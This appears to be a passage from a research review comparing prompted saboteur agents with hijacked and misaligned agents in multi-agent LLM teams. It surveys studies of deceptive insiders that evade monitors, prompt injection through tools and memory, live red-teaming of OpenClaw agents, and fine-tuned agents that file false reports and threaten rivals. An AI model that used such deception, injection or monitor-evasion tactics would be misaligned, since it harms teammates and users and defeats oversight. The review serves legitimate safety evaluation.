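Later work makes the second explanation more plausible. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mislead a group of honest agents. In debates over multiple-choice questions, it cut the group's accuracy from 69% to 25%, while the strongest earlier attack they tested left accuracy at 43%. A monitoring model flagged the trained model in only 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the earlier attack. The models and tasks differ from those in *TAMAS*, so this is not a direct test of the explanation, but it shows that a skilled persuader can mislead other agents.

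It also shows why some refusals should not count towards a team's resilience. Safety training in someone else's model will not stop an attacker who trains their own model to do harm. If a prompted adversary represents this threat, its refusals are an artifact of the experiment, and s is the relevant number. Even s may be too low, since a safety-trained model that agrees to do harm may be less effective than one trained to do it.

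Refusal protects a deployed system when the threat is an instruction sent to the team's own model. Claude-3.5-Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks in *SafeArena*, which helps explain why it completed fewer of them than other models. An experimenter who excluded refused trials would therefore make the system look more dangerous than it is.

Nöther and colleagues use one prompted adversary to represent several threats, including prompt injection, a corrupted copy of a model and an agent bought from a marketplace. A refusal means something different in each case:

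| Threat | Who chooses or shapes the adversary's model | Should its refusals count as protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction sent to the team's own model | The team | Yes |
| Backdoored or swapped model | The attacker | No |
| Hostile party's agent | The hostile party, which can pick a model that complies | No |
| Misaligned agent | The developer, by accident | No, since there is no malicious instruction to refuse |

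The table covers refusals by the adversary. An honest teammate that refuses a harmful request provides real protection, whatever the source of the threat.

Even in the first row, a compliance rate measures compliance with only one wording of the instruction, and a real attacker can try others. If a model complies with half of all attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

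## Are instructed deceivers clumsier than strategic ones?

An agent that always accepts the adversary role can still play it badly. In existing direct comparisons, agents following a single written instruction to deceive usually do less harm than agents that plan ahead or train against the team, in one case less than a fifth as much. But some instructions work far better than others, so a weak result may reflect the particular prompt more than the limits of prompting in general.

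### A fixed lie, a script and a strategy

Suppose a researcher tells the coder in the three-agent team to claim falsely that a certain library function returns a sorted list. The coder makes this claim whatever the tester replies, and chooses only how to word it.

A scripted saboteur has more freedom. It might be prompted to plant subtle bugs and sound helpful, but it chooses the bugs and the excuses. Huang and colleagues' AutoTransform produces saboteurs like this. The prompt still fixes the general approach, and the saboteur starts each run with no record of how the last one went.

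A strategic adversary works out its own approach. It might predict how the tester will react to several possible bugs, plant the one most likely to escape detection, and change tactics if the tester becomes suspicious. It might also learn from earlier runs. There is no sharp line between a strategic adversary and a scripted saboteur, because a capable model may do some of this planning without being told to.

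### Why one prompt gives only a lower bound

Let A be the set of all adversaries that could take a particular seat in team S, with the same information and the same powers. The worst-case performance drop is

D*(S) = max D(S, a), over all a in A.

A prompted adversary p is one member of A, so D*(S) ≥ D(S, p). If a coder told to plant bugs lowers the team's score by 5 points, the worst case is a drop of at least 5 points, and the experiment puts no upper limit on it.

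This bounds the worst case, so a particular real threat may do less harm than the prompted adversary. Someone who hides instructions in a web page, for example, may know nothing about the team. The bound fails if the prompt gives the adversary an advantage that real attackers lack, such as knowledge of its teammates' instructions. Testing several prompts and keeping the most damaging one tightens the bound, although with few trials per prompt, that prompt may have ranked first partly by chance.

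Lower bounds can't tell us which of two designs is safer. Take two imaginary designs. Design A has a reviewer with a checklist of common bugs. Design B has no reviewer, but each coder can change only a small part of the program. Against a fixed prompt, A loses 5 points and B loses 20, so A looks much better. An adaptive adversary then finds bugs that aren't on the checklist, and A loses 30. In design B it can do little except ruin the part it was already ruining, so B loses 22. Both original measurements were valid lower bounds, but anyone who used them to choose A picked the worse design. (Detectors have the same problem if an adversary can learn what they look for.)

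### Changing a sentence in the prompt

In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording matters. A leader and an adviser, both running on GPT-4o mini, had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe. The correct friction factor was 64/Re, where Re is a standard measure of the flow. The adviser was told to pretend that it was always 25/Re and to mislead the team. The leader adopted the adviser's answer in 43% of 30 trials, even though its prompt included a warning about misleading advice.

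Wiesmeier and colleagues' supplement lists 18 variations on the adviser's prompt, with success rates from 7% to 63%. The most successful one told the adviser to say that the false formula was valid only in this specific scenario, but with 30 trials per prompt, its lead over the original could be due to chance. Seven variations did significantly worse than the original, including those that told the adviser to be aggressive, overly kind or creative.

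Telling the adviser to be strategic didn't obviously make it better at misleading the leader. It misled the leader in 43% of trials under the original prompt and in 23% when the prompt added that it should react flexibly to the team. When the prompt left it to devise its own approach, the figure fell to 13%, but the adviser was very good at preventing a decision. Another 67% of trials ended without one, compared with 10% under the original prompt. When the prompt omitted the sentence about misleading the team and only gave the adviser a false formula to promote, it misled the leader in 33% of trials, statistically indistinguishable from the original 43%.

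The choice of lie mattered at least as much. In a problem about a bending beam, the leader accepted the adviser's answer in 3% and 7% of trials when the adviser used a formula for the wrong shape of beam, and in 39% and 53% when it used the right formula but swapped the beam's height and width. A strategic adversary would look for an error that is more likely to be accepted, whereas a fixed prompt contains whichever error the researcher thought of.

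The study's encouraging result for stronger models also needs caution, because the comparison used only the lie about the friction factor, which is rather easy to detect. Leaders running on GPT-4o and o3-mini were never misled by it, and Wiesmeier and colleagues recommend stronger models for high-stakes decisions.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) built a market in which 18 honest agents trade goods, and measured those agents' total benefit from trading. They first compared eight sets of market rules against hard-coded cheats, which always took the goods and never delivered. Mediation, in which a neutral party carries out a trade so that neither side can cheat, worked best. Ng and Shen then replaced the cheats with language-model saboteurs and rewrote the saboteurs' prompt five times to improve it.

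With the first prompt, honest agents ended up 14% better off than with the hard-coded cheats, apparently because the saboteurs gave them more partners to trade with. With the sixth, they ended up 13.3% worse off. By then the saboteurs were citing real trades, adding accusations that nobody could check, and flooding the market with tempting offers. If Ng and Shen had stopped at the first prompt, the saboteurs would have appeared to help honest agents. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the variation may be noise.

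Only mediation was tested against the improved saboteurs, because it had ranked first against the hard-coded ones. Under the sixth prompt its score fell from 1,556 to 1,350, almost the same as the 1,352 that the second-ranked rules had scored against the hard-coded saboteurs. Those rules might have lost more or fewer points under a well-designed attack, so the experiment can't rule out a reversal like the one between designs A and B.

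### Scripts that hide their purpose

A well-written prompt can make an instructed adversary much harder to spot. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote four prompts for agents that do harm while appearing cooperative. One argues for a defensible but inferior solution ("suboptimal fixation"). Another gradually shifts the discussion to a different problem ("reframing"). A third presents invented facts as common knowledge ("fake injection"), and a fourth wastes the team's time with needless checks ("execution delay").

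They put one such agent in a random position in each of three kinds of team, with every agent running on GPT-4o-mini. A decentralised team discusses as equals and votes. A centralised one has a coordinator who hands out the work, and a layered one passes it down from planners to solvers to a validator. There were six sets of tasks, with 100 questions from each. The average losses, in percentage points, work out as follows:

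| Saboteur's script | Decentralised | Centralised | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal fixation | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Fake injection | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Reframing | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Execution delay | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

An experimenter who used only suboptimal fixation would conclude that team structure makes no difference, while one who used only fake injection would conclude that decentralised teams are twice as fragile as centralised ones. Execution delay would seem almost harmless to an experimenter who measured only accuracy, but it raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes, for which users often pay) by roughly 25% in centralised teams and 56% in decentralised ones.

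On some tasks, which team loses more accuracy depends on the script. On the arithmetic word problems of the GSM8K benchmark, fake injection lowered the decentralised team's accuracy by 29 points and the layered team's by 21. Reframing lowered the decentralised team's by 7 and the layered team's by 25. The difference between the teams could be chance under fake injection, but probably isn't under reframing. Xie and colleagues write that layered teams stayed accurate on these problems under every attack, which is hard to reconcile with their fall from 94% to 69% under reframing.

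They also built a detector that questions agents and looks for inconsistent behaviour. They measured it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed saboteurs and false accusations. In centralised teams, it scored above 89 against two openly hostile prompts but only 67 to 78 against the four scripts. The saboteurs ran on the same model in both cases, so the difference came from what the prompts asked for.

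### Plans that change during the game

A prompt can also supply some of the planning that an ordinary saboteur lacks. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in a fishing game. Four agents share a stock of fish, which recovers each month if they take no more than 40 between them. One of them is uncooperative in a specified way, such as being greedy, making threats or lying about its intentions.

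Before the game, a language model (the generator) writes several month-by-month plans for the uncooperative agent. A verifier discards any that break the rules or don't fit the specified behaviour. A scorer rates the rest for fidelity to that behaviour, personal gain, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection, and picks the best. After each month, a refiner reads the conversation and adjusts the rest of the plan, changing as little as possible.

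The "system health" score combines how long the fish last, how much the agents catch, how equally they share it and how often they overfish. A cooperative group scored 100. The score fell to 51.1 with a single generated plan, 27.0 with the best of several plans, and 16.1 with the full system, which also adapts the plan. Most of the extra damage therefore came from selecting a good plan before the game rather than from adapting it. That makes sense because the refiner is allowed to change little. An agent that starts out greedy has to stay greedy, even if lying would now work better.

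Human judges agreed that 96.7% of the simulated agents showed the intended behaviour, which is evidence that the agents were coherent but not that they were covert. The greedy agent's instructions tell it to be openly selfish, and its top-ranked plan has it announce "maximum extraction mode" in the first month. The scorer still gave this plan full marks for detectability, a criterion meant to reward plans that are hard to detect. Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that detection prompts easily caught threats and greed but mostly missed strategic deception and panic buying. In their game, the greedy agents also destroyed the stock faster than the liars did, so the most harmful agents were not the best hidden.

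### An insider that learned its targets

*Persuasion from Within*, by Ju and colleagues, gives the clearest measure of what a prompt leaves out, because it compares a prompted insider with a trained one built on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. The insider debates multiple-choice questions with three honest agents and tries to persuade them to choose a particular wrong answer.

To train the insider, they first collected transcripts of the honest agents' debates and taught another small model to imitate those agents. This "world model" lets the insider practise without the real team. It predicted an honest agent's next answer 82.7% of the time. The honest agents' own model gave the same answer to a repeated question only 84.7% of the time, so the world model had little room to improve. The insider then learned by trial and error which messages swayed the imitation agents. In a real debate,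 it drafts several messages, uses the world model to predict the effect of each, and sends the most promising one.

Without an insider, the honest agents were right 68.9% of the time. Each part of the method did this much damage:

| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 61.0% | 7.9 |
| Prompted, choosing among drafts | 55.2% | 13.7 |
| Trained, sending its first draft | 31.9% | 37.0 |
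| Trained, choosing among drafts | 25.4% | 43.5 |

The full attack did about five and a half times as much damage as the prompt alone, and most of the increase came from training. The insider learned what works on these particular agents, but it didn't learn to be especially subtle. In one example, an honest agent had correctly answered that 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. The insider confidently stated that the sum was 12 and that the group had already agreed. A human reader would find this lie clumsy, but the honest agent changed its answer.

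In a second test, three honest agents tried to gather at one position on a line while the insider kept them apart. The prompted insider reduced their success rate from 45.8% to 32.4%, which is no worse than the effect of an agent that moved at random (30.4%). The trained insider reduced it to 14.0%. This test also shows what happens to conclusions about defences:

| Defence | No insider | Prompted insider | Trained insider |
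|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| W-MSR: ignore extreme positions | 45.8% | 46.9% | 23.3% |
| CP-WBFT: favour confident messages | 71.5% | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| SAC: filter messages by meaning | 25.1% | 29.4% | 13.7% |

(The first W-MSR figure repeats the undefended rate.) W-MSR and SAC seem to remove the harm completely against the prompted insider, but against the trained one, groups using W-MSR lose 22.5 points and groups using SAC lose 11.4. CP-WBFT improves the success rate by 9 points under the prompted insider and not at all under the trained one. Yet the four rows rank in the same order by performance drop for both insiders. Testing with the prompted insider gave a badly wrong estimate of the size of the threat but a correct ranking, so reversals are possible but not inevitable. SAC ranks first partly because its groups mostly fail even without an insider, which leaves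 little room for a drop.

A stronger model might need less training to be persuasive, so the factor of five and a half shouldn't be applied to prompted adversaries in general. Training also doesn't always help much. In the gathering game, an insider trained only to imitate recorded saboteurs did no more damage than the prompted one, leaving the success rate at 32.5%. Ju and colleagues' full attack was ineffective in the same game when the honest agents ran on Gemma-3-12B.

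Even their trained insider gives only a lower bound on how well such an attacker can do, because they never retrained it to beat a defence. When they trained the honest agents to resist its arguments, those agents' debate accuracy was 68.8% under attack and 71.3% without an attack. An insider trained against these more resistant agents might do better.

### Evidence from simulated users

Simulated users can easily be compared with real people, a check that most adversary experiments lack because real malicious agents are hard to find. Phan and colleagues tested a GPT-5.5 agent on customer-service tasks, and its success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when leading commercial models played the customers than when real people did. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compared 31 simulators with 451 people, found that the simulated customers were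 more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less when things went wrong, which may explain the difference. For similar reasons, a model trained to be a helpful assistant may be a half-hearted saboteur when told to be malicious.

The obvious remedy is to write the difficult behaviour into the prompt, but the model may then overdo it. Phan and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) on "directive amplification", in which hand-written directions produce exaggerated behaviour, to a degree that depends on the backbone model. A simulated customer told to be impatient may become a caricature, and a saboteur told to be deceptive might likewise overact and give itself away.

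Small changes in instructions can also change the results on individual tasks without changing the average much. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), asking a simulated user to say "please" and "thank you" less often lowered an agent's overall success rate only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band.

The analogy is limited because simulators don't all err in the same direction or share the same faults. Two small models not trained to act as users made Phan and colleagues' tasks about 15 points harder than real people did, while simulators trained for that role came within 10.3 points of the human result. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real users objected more often when an assistant challenged them (20.5%) than when it agreed with them (8.2%). One GPT-based simulator objected 27.1% of the time in both cases,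 but another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones came close to the human pattern.

A more basic difference is that a simulated customer is supposed to behave like a typical person, whereas someone testing a team's resilience may care most about the worst adversary. A real misaligned agent would also be a language model, perhaps with the same polite and cooperative habits that make models unconvincing as customers, so those habits might make a simulated saboteur more realistic.

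## Does a hijacked agent behave like one instructed to be malicious?

Researchers can hijack agents themselves, but many use an instructed agent as a substitute for a hijacked one. Kavathekar and colleagues, for example, define a compromised agent as one with malicious text added to its system prompt and nothing else changed. Nöther and colleagues also use instructed agents this way, but they ran two kinds of injection against the same teams as well. In their headline figures, the instructed agent is usually more dangerous than the hijacked one, but that result depends on how they counted successes, and much of it reverses if each attack gets a single attempt.

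### How a hijacking reaches an agent

Attackers usually hijack agents through indirect prompt injection. As *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads for the user's task, such as an email or a tool's output, and never talks to the agent. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an ordinary user can trigger the attack just by asking the agent to fetch the poisoned data.

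Three things have to happen before such an attack does harm. The agent must read the text (with probability r), it must then obey it (h), and once hijacked it must achieve the attacker's goal, perhaps with its teammates' help (g). The chance that one attempt succeeds is

r × h × g.

A prompted-adversary experiment skips the first two steps and is meant to measure g. Most injection tests skip only the first. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) notes that the usual baseline assumes the agent always retrieves the malicious text, which a real attacker has to arrange. Suppose r is 0.1, h is 0.4 and g is 0.8. The attack success rate would be 80% in a prompted-adversary experiment, 32% in an injection test and 3.2% for a real attacker. These rates could all hold even if the hijacked agent were exactly as dangerous as the prompted one.

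In a team of agents, the one that reads malicious text may not be the one that the text hijacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a team with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. Each had its own copy of CaMeL, a defence that stops untrusted data from changing an agent's plan. The user asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, but a malicious database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the entry still hijacked the team through the notification agent, which received it as part of its instructions. An experimenter who corrupts one agent's system prompt has to guess in advance which agent an attack would hijack.

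### What the two agents have to work with

The experimenter gives a prompted saboteur consistent instructions, but a hijacked agent still has its benign system prompt, which the injected text contradicts. The agent may follow the attacker, return to its job, or do both.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) reports a small example with three robots. When the attacker hijacked the first robot, the attacker's goal displaced the team's task in three of five trials, and the team completed both in the other two. When the attacker hijacked the robot that normally contributed least, the other two worked harder and more than made up for it. (One model seems to have controlled all three robots through a shared prompt, so teams of separate agents may not compensate in the same way.)

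A hijacked agent and one instructed to be malicious also differ in what they know. Chu classes the indirect attacker as an outsider with "black-box" knowledge, meaning the attacker cannot see inside the system. The hijacked agent often does know its teammates' names and roles, because its honest prompt lists them, but it lacks a plan for manipulating those teammates. Nöther and colleagues supply part of such a plan in their prompts. In their software team, for instance, they tell each corrupted specialist that it can reach the others only through the chief executive and must convince the chief executive to pass on the harmful request.

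Finally, a malicious system prompt is in the agent's context on every turn, whereas injected text may stop influencing the agent unless it gets into a memory or instruction file that the agent rereads.

### BAD-ACTS: three attacks on the same teams

Nöther and colleagues' benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five environments:

- a travel-planning team of five agents that can all talk to each other;
- a personal assistant, with a planner directing four specialists;
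- a financial newspaper, with six agents in a hierarchy;
- a software company, with a chief executive directing six specialists;
- a debate on medical questions among five copies of one model, which speak in a fixed order.

The core dataset contains 238 harmful actions, such as deleting the user's files, sending a message in a celebrity's name or adding an advertisement to an article. Language models drafted the actions, and the researchers checked and edited each one by hand. Another 699 actions, which they did not edit individually, are for training adversaries and defences. The tools are simulated, and a run counts as a success if the right keywords appear in the relevant messages or tool calls. This check agreed with human judgement in 98 of 100 sampled runs.

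In the main experiment, each agent takes a turn as the adversary and is told to manipulate the others into a specific harmful action without raising suspicion. Nöther and colleagues exclude cases where the adversary is the agent that would carry out the action, so it can't do the harm itself. All the agents use the same model, and a run ends when the orchestrator closes it or after 50 turns.

There are two injection conditions. In direct injection, the attacker adds a line to the user's request, telling the agents to drop their instructions and carry out the harmful action. In the other condition, the attacker corrupts a tool's output with a similar line, which tells whichever agent reads it to repeat an order addressed to a particular teammate. These are the attack success rates for the six models that faced all three attacks:

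| Model | Instructed agent | Direct injection | Corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-70b | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that adversarial agents are much more effective than injections. This fits the results for Llama-70b, where the instructed agent beats the corrupted tool by 51 points. But its lead over the tool is only 11 points for Qwen2.5 and 2.5 points for Qwen3, where direct injection slightly outperforms the instructed agent.

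### Several attempts against one

In the figures for the instructed agent, a harmful action counts as achieved if any of the agents brought it about during its turn as the adversary. In the software company, this gives the attack up to six attempts at each action, while direct injection gets only one because it can be placed only in the user's request.

Nöther and colleagues also report success rates averaged over the agents that played the adversary. Across the five environments, these rates average 41.8% for Llama-70b, 32.9% for Qwen2.5 and 22.4% for Qwen3. (The paper's overall averages are a quarter higher because it divides the sum of the five environments' rates by four.) By this measure, direct injection succeeds more often than the instructed agent for all three models in every environment.

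The debate environment has no tools, so the corrupted tool can be compared with instructed agents only in the other four environments. There, the average instructed agent succeeds in about 44% of runs with Llama-70b, 36% with Qwen2.5 and 27% with Qwen3. The corrupted tool succeeds less often with Llama-70b (30.9%) but more often with Qwen2.5 (59.4%) and Qwen3 (37.6%).

The results for the two Qwen models are surprising. A corrupted-tool test measures h × g, which can't be larger than g. If each figure reflects one corrupted source per run, the hijacked Qwen agents must have been more effective than the average instructed one, even if every injection took hold. This may be because a saboteur told to be subtle tries to persuade its teammates, which may fail, whereas the injected line is a plain order that a teammate may carry out. Some instructed agents may also have refused or softened the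 role.

Averaging over all the agents may not be the right measure either, since an attacker who could choose would pick the most powerful one. In the financial newspaper, an instructed chief editor got an editor to perform the harmful action in 88% of cases, while an instructed assistant, whose job is to look things up, did so in 9%. But indirect injections tend to arrive through agents that look things up. Nöther and colleagues found that weather agents, researchers and browsers were weaker adversaries than planners and orchestrators. Counting a success by any agent therefore assumes that hijackers can choose which agent to hijack, which they may not be able to do.

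### One model in matching environments

The averages also hide large differences between environments. These are the results for Qwen3:

| Environment | Instructed, any agent succeeds | Instructed, average agent | Direct injection | Corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 94.6% | 64.6% | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| Personal assistant | 20.4% | 13.2% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| Financial newspaper | 42.4% | 18.7% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
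| Software company | 30.3% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Debate | 13.0% | 3.0% | 40.7% | No tools |

Excluding the debate raises the overall figure for instructed agents from 40.1% to 46.9% and widens their lead over the corrupted tool from 2.5 points to about 9. That lead is an average of opposite results. The figure is 49 points higher for instructed agents in travel planning, but 53 points higher for the corrupted tool in the personal assistant.

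The personal assistant result may be partly due to a mistake in the prompts. The published prompts for its corrupted note, bank, browser and calendar agents list a recommender, a messaging agent and a ticketing agent as teammates, but those three belong to the travel environment. A corrupted agent that asks the ticketing agent for help will not get any. The effect can't have been severe, since at least one instructed agent succeeded in 70% of cases when the model was Llama-70b, but the mistake makes the comparison unfair to the instructed agents.

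The injected line, on the other hand, used the same format in which the planner hands out work, so it may have looked like a genuine assignment. The format can't be the whole explanation, because the software company uses it too and the corrupted tool almost never worked there with Qwen3. (With Qwen2.5 it worked in 65% of cases.)

### The route or the attacker's skill?

Nöther and colleagues explain their headline gap by saying that agents are better manipulators than static attacks. This is plausible, but it attributes the gap to the attacker's skill rather than to the route of attack (injection or instruction). Their injections were fixed one-line strings, while the instructed agent could compose new arguments and respond to objections for up to 50 turns. BAD-ACTS therefore compares a fairly skilled attacker on one route with a crude one on the other. Separating the effects of skill and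 route would require testing both a crude and a skilled attacker on each route.

Repeating an injection can raise its success rate. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt aimed at a root agent and its sub-agents failed in all five trials when sent once, but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times.

Which injection route works better also varies between studies. In BAD-ACTS, direct injection succeeded more often than the corrupted tool for all six models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found the reverse in a different team of six agents, where direct injection succeeded in 19% of attempts and injection through tool outputs in 43%. The paper suggests that modern system prompts already give some protection against direct injection. Chu cites success rates of 50% to 80% against coding agents in commercial use, also well above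 most of the BAD-ACTS figures for tools. The 30.9% for Llama-70b is best read as a lower bound on what a hijacker could do to that team.

It is also unclear whether defences that work against instructed saboteurs would work against hijacked agents. Nöther and colleagues tested a "guardian", an extra agent that reads the team's messages and ends the run if it judges an agent to be adversarial. It cut the success of instructed saboteurs by between 27% and 63%, depending on the model, but they report no such figures for the injections. A guardian that looks for adversarial agents might well miss an instruction injected into the user's own request.

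### Twenty researchers against live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) involved much more capable attackers. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to subvert six agents built with the open-source software OpenClaw. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Unlike a line of text in a database, the attackers could read an agent's replies and change their approach.

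| What the attackers tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| Asking for files and emails as a stranger | The agents mostly complied, and one handed over 124 email records |
| Getting an identity number out of the owner's email | The agent refused a direct request, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it |
| Posing as the owner | The agent refused in a channel where it knew the attacker, but obeyed in a new private one |
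| Planting rules in a document linked from the agent's memory | The agent followed them |
| Using disguised orders in text and images to make an agent spread an attack | The agent refused every version |
| Asking an agent to forge an email's sender | The agent refused |
| Asking an agent to alter stored emails | The agent refused |
| Telling two agents by email that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts | Both agents refused to switch allegiance |

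The planted rules produced the behaviour closest to that of a prompted saboteur. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and added rules to it. Ash then emailed another agent to try to make it shut down, and removed people from the server. A hijacked agent can manipulate its teammates, as the agents in BAD-ACTS do when instructed to.

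Ash was much less secretive than the saboteurs in BAD-ACTS, though. It volunteered the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained what the document was for. The saboteurs have orders to avoid suspicion, but nothing in Ash's situation suggested that it should hide the rules. An attacker could add an order to keep quiet.

Ash's behaviour also depended heavily on where the malicious text ended up. OpenClaw reloads an agent's instruction files on every turn and lets the agent edit them. The researcher who posed as the owner got Ash to wipe these files, change its name and give administrative rights to someone else. The attacker's text then had roughly the position of a system prompt, so Ash was in much the same state as a prompted adversary. Pressure that stayed in the conversation was easier to undo. Another researcher spent over an hour getting Ash to agree to leave the server, but a single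 message from the real owner made it stay.

The evidence that compromise spreads between agents is weaker. Ash passed the link to Jarvis without being asked, which gave the attacker a route to a second agent, but Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis then followed the malicious rules. The attempt to broadcast an attack through an agent failed at the first agent. In another case, an agent called Doug refused a request to move a file, noticed that its teammate Mira had agreed to the same request, and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation. Mira said it would stop complying.

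In a further test after the two weeks, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a named person was a danger to others, and Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts. The hijacker didn't need to give Ash a harmful goal, because its instructions presented the task as passing on an urgent warning from its owner. Prompted adversaries are a poor model of this kind of hijacking because they are told that their goal is hidden and harmful.

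These results don't give a success rate, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities and did not record every failed attempt. They also had no prompted adversary in the same setting for comparison. In a later web version, they add that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against letting untrusted people talk to the agents. A better-protected system might have stopped several of the successful attacks.

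### When a prompted adversary overstates the threat, and when it understates it

Prompted-adversary experiments usually overestimate how often a hijacking attempt will succeed, because they assume that the agent has read and obeyed the attacker's text. The overestimate is largest when the attacker gets one try with a generic line of text, and when the only agents that read outside content have little influence over the rest. Reporting the success of any corrupted agent, as BAD-ACTS does, raises the estimate further.

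The result could overestimate or underestimate the damage done after an agent is hijacked. It is likely to be too high if the injected text works only briefly or the agent goes back to its original task. It is likely to be too low if the prompted agent is reluctant or badly briefed, or if the attacker can watch the team and try again. It may also be too low if the team carries out orders without much thought, since the hijacker then needs no skill at deception. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, found that specialists given only small steps, such as clicking a button, often cannot see the harmful purpose behind them. In one example, a specialist did see it and refused, so the orchestrator gave the task to another specialist, which completed it.

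A hijacked agent behaves most like one instructed to be malicious when the attacker has rewritten its standing instructions or lasting memory and knows something about the team. For the more common case of a poisoned web page or document, a prompted adversary can help researchers explore what a hijacked agent might do, but they need real injections to find out how often hijacking happens.

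## Does an agent that is misaligned without instruction behave like a prompted one?

Researchers can produce a hijacked agent on demand, but not a naturally misaligned one. The evidence therefore comes from models trained to be bad, from ordinary models in a game that gives them a reason to deceive, and from incidents at OpenAI in 2026. In all three, the agents chose whom to deceive, and when, differently from agents following a malicious prompt. In the one direct comparison, the defence that worked best against prompted agents was usually not the one that worked best against trained agents.

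### Making an agent bad by training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues got a similar result from models that had learned to cheat for rewards during training, without using any deliberately bad examples. A developer could therefore create a misaligned agent by accident.

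Ye and Steinhardt used emergent misalignment to make bad agents that nobody had told to misbehave, and compared them with prompted ones. The agents compete in three simulated environments:

- In the social environment, each agent advertises a product, and its reward is the number of votes its posts get from 64 simulated users.
- In the chatbot environment, pairs of agents answer the same request, and five simulated users choose the winner.
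- In the fishing environment, agents harvest from a shared lake. The stock regrows, but overfishing can destroy it for everyone.

Each environment has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. Any agent can report another for breaking them, and under the simplest form of enforcement, one report permanently removes the accused agent. Each run lasts 15 rounds, and half of the agents are bad. Each setting is run with eight random seeds. All the agents in the main experiments use versions of Qwen3-NEXT-80B.

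The fine-tuned agents were trained on a mixture of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting anyone, and they have instructions to follow the rules. The prompted agents come in three kinds. Some are told to win at all costs, some get the same order plus a hint that the enforcement system could eliminate rivals, and some are explicitly told to use reports to eliminate rivals.

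### False reports where they pay

The prompted agents broke the rules most often, followed by the fine-tuned agents and then the good agents. Ye and Steinhardt show these rates only in charts. On this measure, a prompted adversary looks like a more extreme version of a misaligned one.

No single prompt reproduced the fine-tuned agents' pattern of false reports in all three environments. In the social and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good agents did. Agents told to win at all costs filed only modestly more than the good agents, unless their prompt also hinted at abusing the system, which brought them close to the fine-tuned level. In the fishing environment, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, and even the prompted agents without the hint filed false ones far more often.

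Ye and Steinhardt interpret the fine-tuned agents' behaviour as strategic. In advertising, an agent benefits from removing any rival, whether or not that rival follows the rules. In fishing, only the rivals who overfish are worth removing, and an accurate report is enough to remove them. Some of the agents' written reasoning supports this interpretation. One fine-tuned agent decided to report a competitor with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition", and only the bad agents reasoned this way explicitly. A few also threatened competitors in private messages or tried to recruit others to file reports.

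But this interpretation has some problems. Removing a moderate fisher leaves more fish for everyone else, so a purely selfish agent would have some reason to report innocent fishers there too. Fine-tuned agents also didn't file more false reports when they had more rivals or could see more of their rivals' posts, as a careful strategist might. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that current models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to the intensity of competition.

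Accurate reports may be easier to make in the fishing environment, where every agent sees how much the others caught. They would also be more common there by chance if more agents broke the rules, but that doesn't explain the difference between the fishing and chatbot environments. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to check their automated judge, the judge flagged 55% of agents in the fishing environment, 56% in the chatbot one and 31% in the social one. An agent that picked its targets at random would therefore have been right about equally often in the fishing and chatbot environments.

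The prompted agents' behaviour in the fishery may come from the wording of their prompts. All three prompts tell the agent that it is in a "zero-sum arena", that it must override every constraint, and that the other agents will be eliminated. The fine-tuned agents were given no such description. It fits a fishery poorly, because restraint keeps the stock alive. An agent that took it literally would attack everyone, which would be consistent with most of the agents in the fishery being gone within three rounds.

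The comparison is also flawed because the fine-tuned agents used the "Instruct" version of the model, while the prompted ones used the "Think" version, which reasons at length before answering. Some of the difference between the two groups of agents may come from the model version.

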